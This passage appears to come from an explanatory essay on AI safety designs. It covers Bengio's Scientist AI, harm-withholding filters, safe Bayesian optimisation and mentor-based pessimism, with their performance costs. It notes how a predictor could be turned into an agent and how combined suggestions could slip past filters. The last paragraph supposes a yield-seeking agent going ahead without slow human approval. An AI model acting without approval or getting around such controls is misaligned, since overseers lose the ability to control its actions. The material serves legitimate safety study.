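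Asking for a forecast that nobody will see doesn't solve the problem for experiments, because a suggested experiment is useful only if somebody acts on it. The choice of experiments also determines what people learn next. If the system suggests ten trials above 180 degrees and none on pump wear, the operators will learn a lot about heat and little about wear. Ranking experiments by information gain can cause this even if the system has no preference about the results.

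A filter could catch some dangerous suggestions. The 2026 design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an increase from 0.1% to 1% raises them by 2.3. But somebody has to specify the harm. Many suggestions that each pass the filter could also do serious damage together, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge developers would need to check for this separately.

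The incentives come back if an agent runs the experiments. An agent in charge of raising the yield would have the same reason as before to try 190 degrees, and it would also have a ranked list of informative trials. The 2025 proposal warns that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and telling it what happened. The 2026 proof doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor. Lu and Bengio would therefore combine the Predictor with limits on permissions and network access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent can't influence.

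Developers may also be unwilling to build it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that the long-term plan requires training the main components from scratch, and that finding out whether the design can work with today's training methods would take substantial research. They call whatever developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance, a "safety tax". A higher tax makes developers more likely to choose something less safe.

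### How much slower would the agent learn?

| Design | Main delay | What the agent may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safe optimisation | Several small steps instead of one large one | Anything on the far side of a dangerous range |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Long periods in which the mentor acts | What happens if it takes an option that looks risky and the mentor never tries |
| Information for the current decision only | Little or none on the current task | Facts that would help only with later tasks |
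| Scientist AI | Waiting for people to approve and run trials | Whatever people decline to test |

In the pressure example, safe optimisation took three steps to include 190 degrees. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines its goal as finding only the best setting in the largest safe range reachable from its starting point, so it could never reach a better setting at 200 if those between 192 and 196 were dangerous. SafeOpt also wastes trials by extending the safe range in directions already known to be worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes a method that extends it only where the best setting might be.

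A mentor can keep stepping in for a very long time. Under the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the agent has a 1% chance at step one million of starting a period of mentor control. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, that period lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in charge roughly 70% of the time. At step one billion, the mentor is still in charge about 26% of the time.

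With a Scientist AI, the delay depends on how long people take to approve each trial. If approval takes two days and a trial takes one, ten trials take 30 days instead of ten. People could approve all ten at once, but then the system couldn't use one result to choose the next trial, and choosing trials that way made the search for the alarm threshold so fast.

Delay can make an agent less safe. When approval is slow, an agent whose only goal is yield has a reason to go ahead without it, just as it does when the engineer is slow to answer.
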